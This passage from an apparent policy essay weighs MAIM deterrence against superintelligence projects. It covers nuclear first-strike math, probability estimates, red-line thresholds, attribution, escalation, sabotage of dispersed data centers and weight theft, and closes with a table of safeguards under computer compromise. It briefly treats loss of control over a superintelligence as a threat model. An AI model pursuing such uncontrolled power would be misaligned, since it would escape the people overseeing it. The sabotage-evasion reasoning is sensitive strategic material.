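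The comparison with nuclear weapons goes only so far. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike that costs *I*, disarms the enemy with probability *p* and brings damage *D* if it fails. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 12 when the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, but 910 when it has a 10 percent chance. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make it safe for both sides to wait. Waiting is not safe in the paper's model of an AI race, because a leader who controls a superintelligence leaves the other side unable to retaliate, and a leader who loses control of it ruins both sides. MAIM tries to solve this by having states act before the superintelligence exists.

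Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States gets superintelligence (70 percent likely, in his view). Second, China delays American development by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent). Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The estimates are one analyst's judgment, but they make the prediction unlikely overall even though he considers each step more likely than not.

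#### Thresholds

A nuclear attack is obvious, while AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD has a clear red line. Delaney adds that a country could enlarge its training runs in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also says that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line, and finds that MAIM falls short of the conditions for stable deterrence.

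In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the proposal does draw a red line at AI systems that do AI research entirely on their own. Abecassis argued that such systems might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. They also argue that a vague threat can deter, since American generals have never defined exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

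The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a rival would need spies or inspectors to learn whether people still play a meaningful part in a laboratory's research. If people's share of the work shrinks from 20 percent to 10 and then to 2, two governments could easily disagree about when the research became fully autonomous. The proposed exchanges of information would reduce this problem, but they require some of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to do without.

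#### Attribution

Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that a victim could tell who had attacked it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) discusses the possibility that confident attribution becomes impossible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because sabotage stops a project no matter who carries it out.

They are right about the immediate effect, but they also want early sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack cannot do that if the victim blames criminals, a software fault or its own AI agents. The victim could also retaliate against the wrong country. To make sabotage a warning, a state would have to admit to it, at least privately, which increases the risk of retaliation.

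#### Escalation

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues warned that poor intelligence might lead states to attack too early. They also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter states, because a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. They argue that gradual, predictable sabotage is safer than a sudden attack by a frightened government, and that even a state that ignored the threat would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down.

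Other work supports part of this reply. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that a country would have to meet many demanding technical conditions to gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, but that rivals might still fear such an advantage enough to consider preventive conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the risk of escalation rises both under deterrence and in an open race. It predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make forbidden projects easier.

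Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, and think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might take the risk if it saw clear signs that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. This suggests that the threat is least credible early, when limited sabotage might be enough. It becomes most credible late, when a frightened government has the least time to check its information.

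A treaty could make the rules clearer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty with the limit of 16 H100s, provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that tries to build superintelligence. Narrow airstrikes would be a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and would have to stop once the threat was gone. A written limit and an open procedure address much of the criticism about thresholds and attribution, but a nuclear-armed state might still retaliate.

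#### Sabotage, small sites and stolen copies

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily. This argument works for a 100 MW site, but not for 131 small ones. An inspector who finds one small site has evidence of a violation, but a saboteur has to find most of them, since disabling 20 would leave 111 and make the training run only about 18 percent longer. Sabotage is also useless against a finished model if its owner or a thief has another copy of the weights.

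MAIM also conflicts with protecting weights. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should not pursue security level 5, so that rivals can see into projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks instead of missiles. But other states, and perhaps criminals, could use the same openings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, a US strategy of threatening sanctions and other responses to the theft of weights or attacks on AI infrastructure. A government that adopted this strategy would treat sabotage of its AI projects as hostile, whereas under MAIM states are meant to tolerate it.

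### What each safeguard still needs

The table assumes that an attacker has taken over the computer in the middle column.

| Safeguard | Computer that must be trusted | What is left after compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip-making | Factories' production and shipping records | A physical recount, or a halt to production |
| On-site inspection | None for counting; the database if inspectors store results there | Signed paper copies and a second count |
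| Satellite and infrared images | The inspecting state's satellites and archive | Commercial images and visits |
| Grid monitoring | The utility's meters and network | Portable meters and random visits, if inspectors have an honest list of buildings |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The tip line, if it is electronic | Meetings in person, though exposed witnesses may be in danger |
| Published safety plans | None once many people have copies | The public copies |
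| Liability | The company's logs | Witnesses, victims' records and any offline copy of the logs |
| Offline equipment | The device itself, if it contains a processor | Other devices, and a manual power switch |
| Preparation for wide access | Screening databases and defensive AI | Spare parts, vaccines and paper procedures |
| Mutual espionage | The spy's own systems and the rival's files | Little, because the evidence may be false |
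| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | The intelligence systems that identify the target | Physical attacks, with a risk of hitting the wrong target and starting a war |
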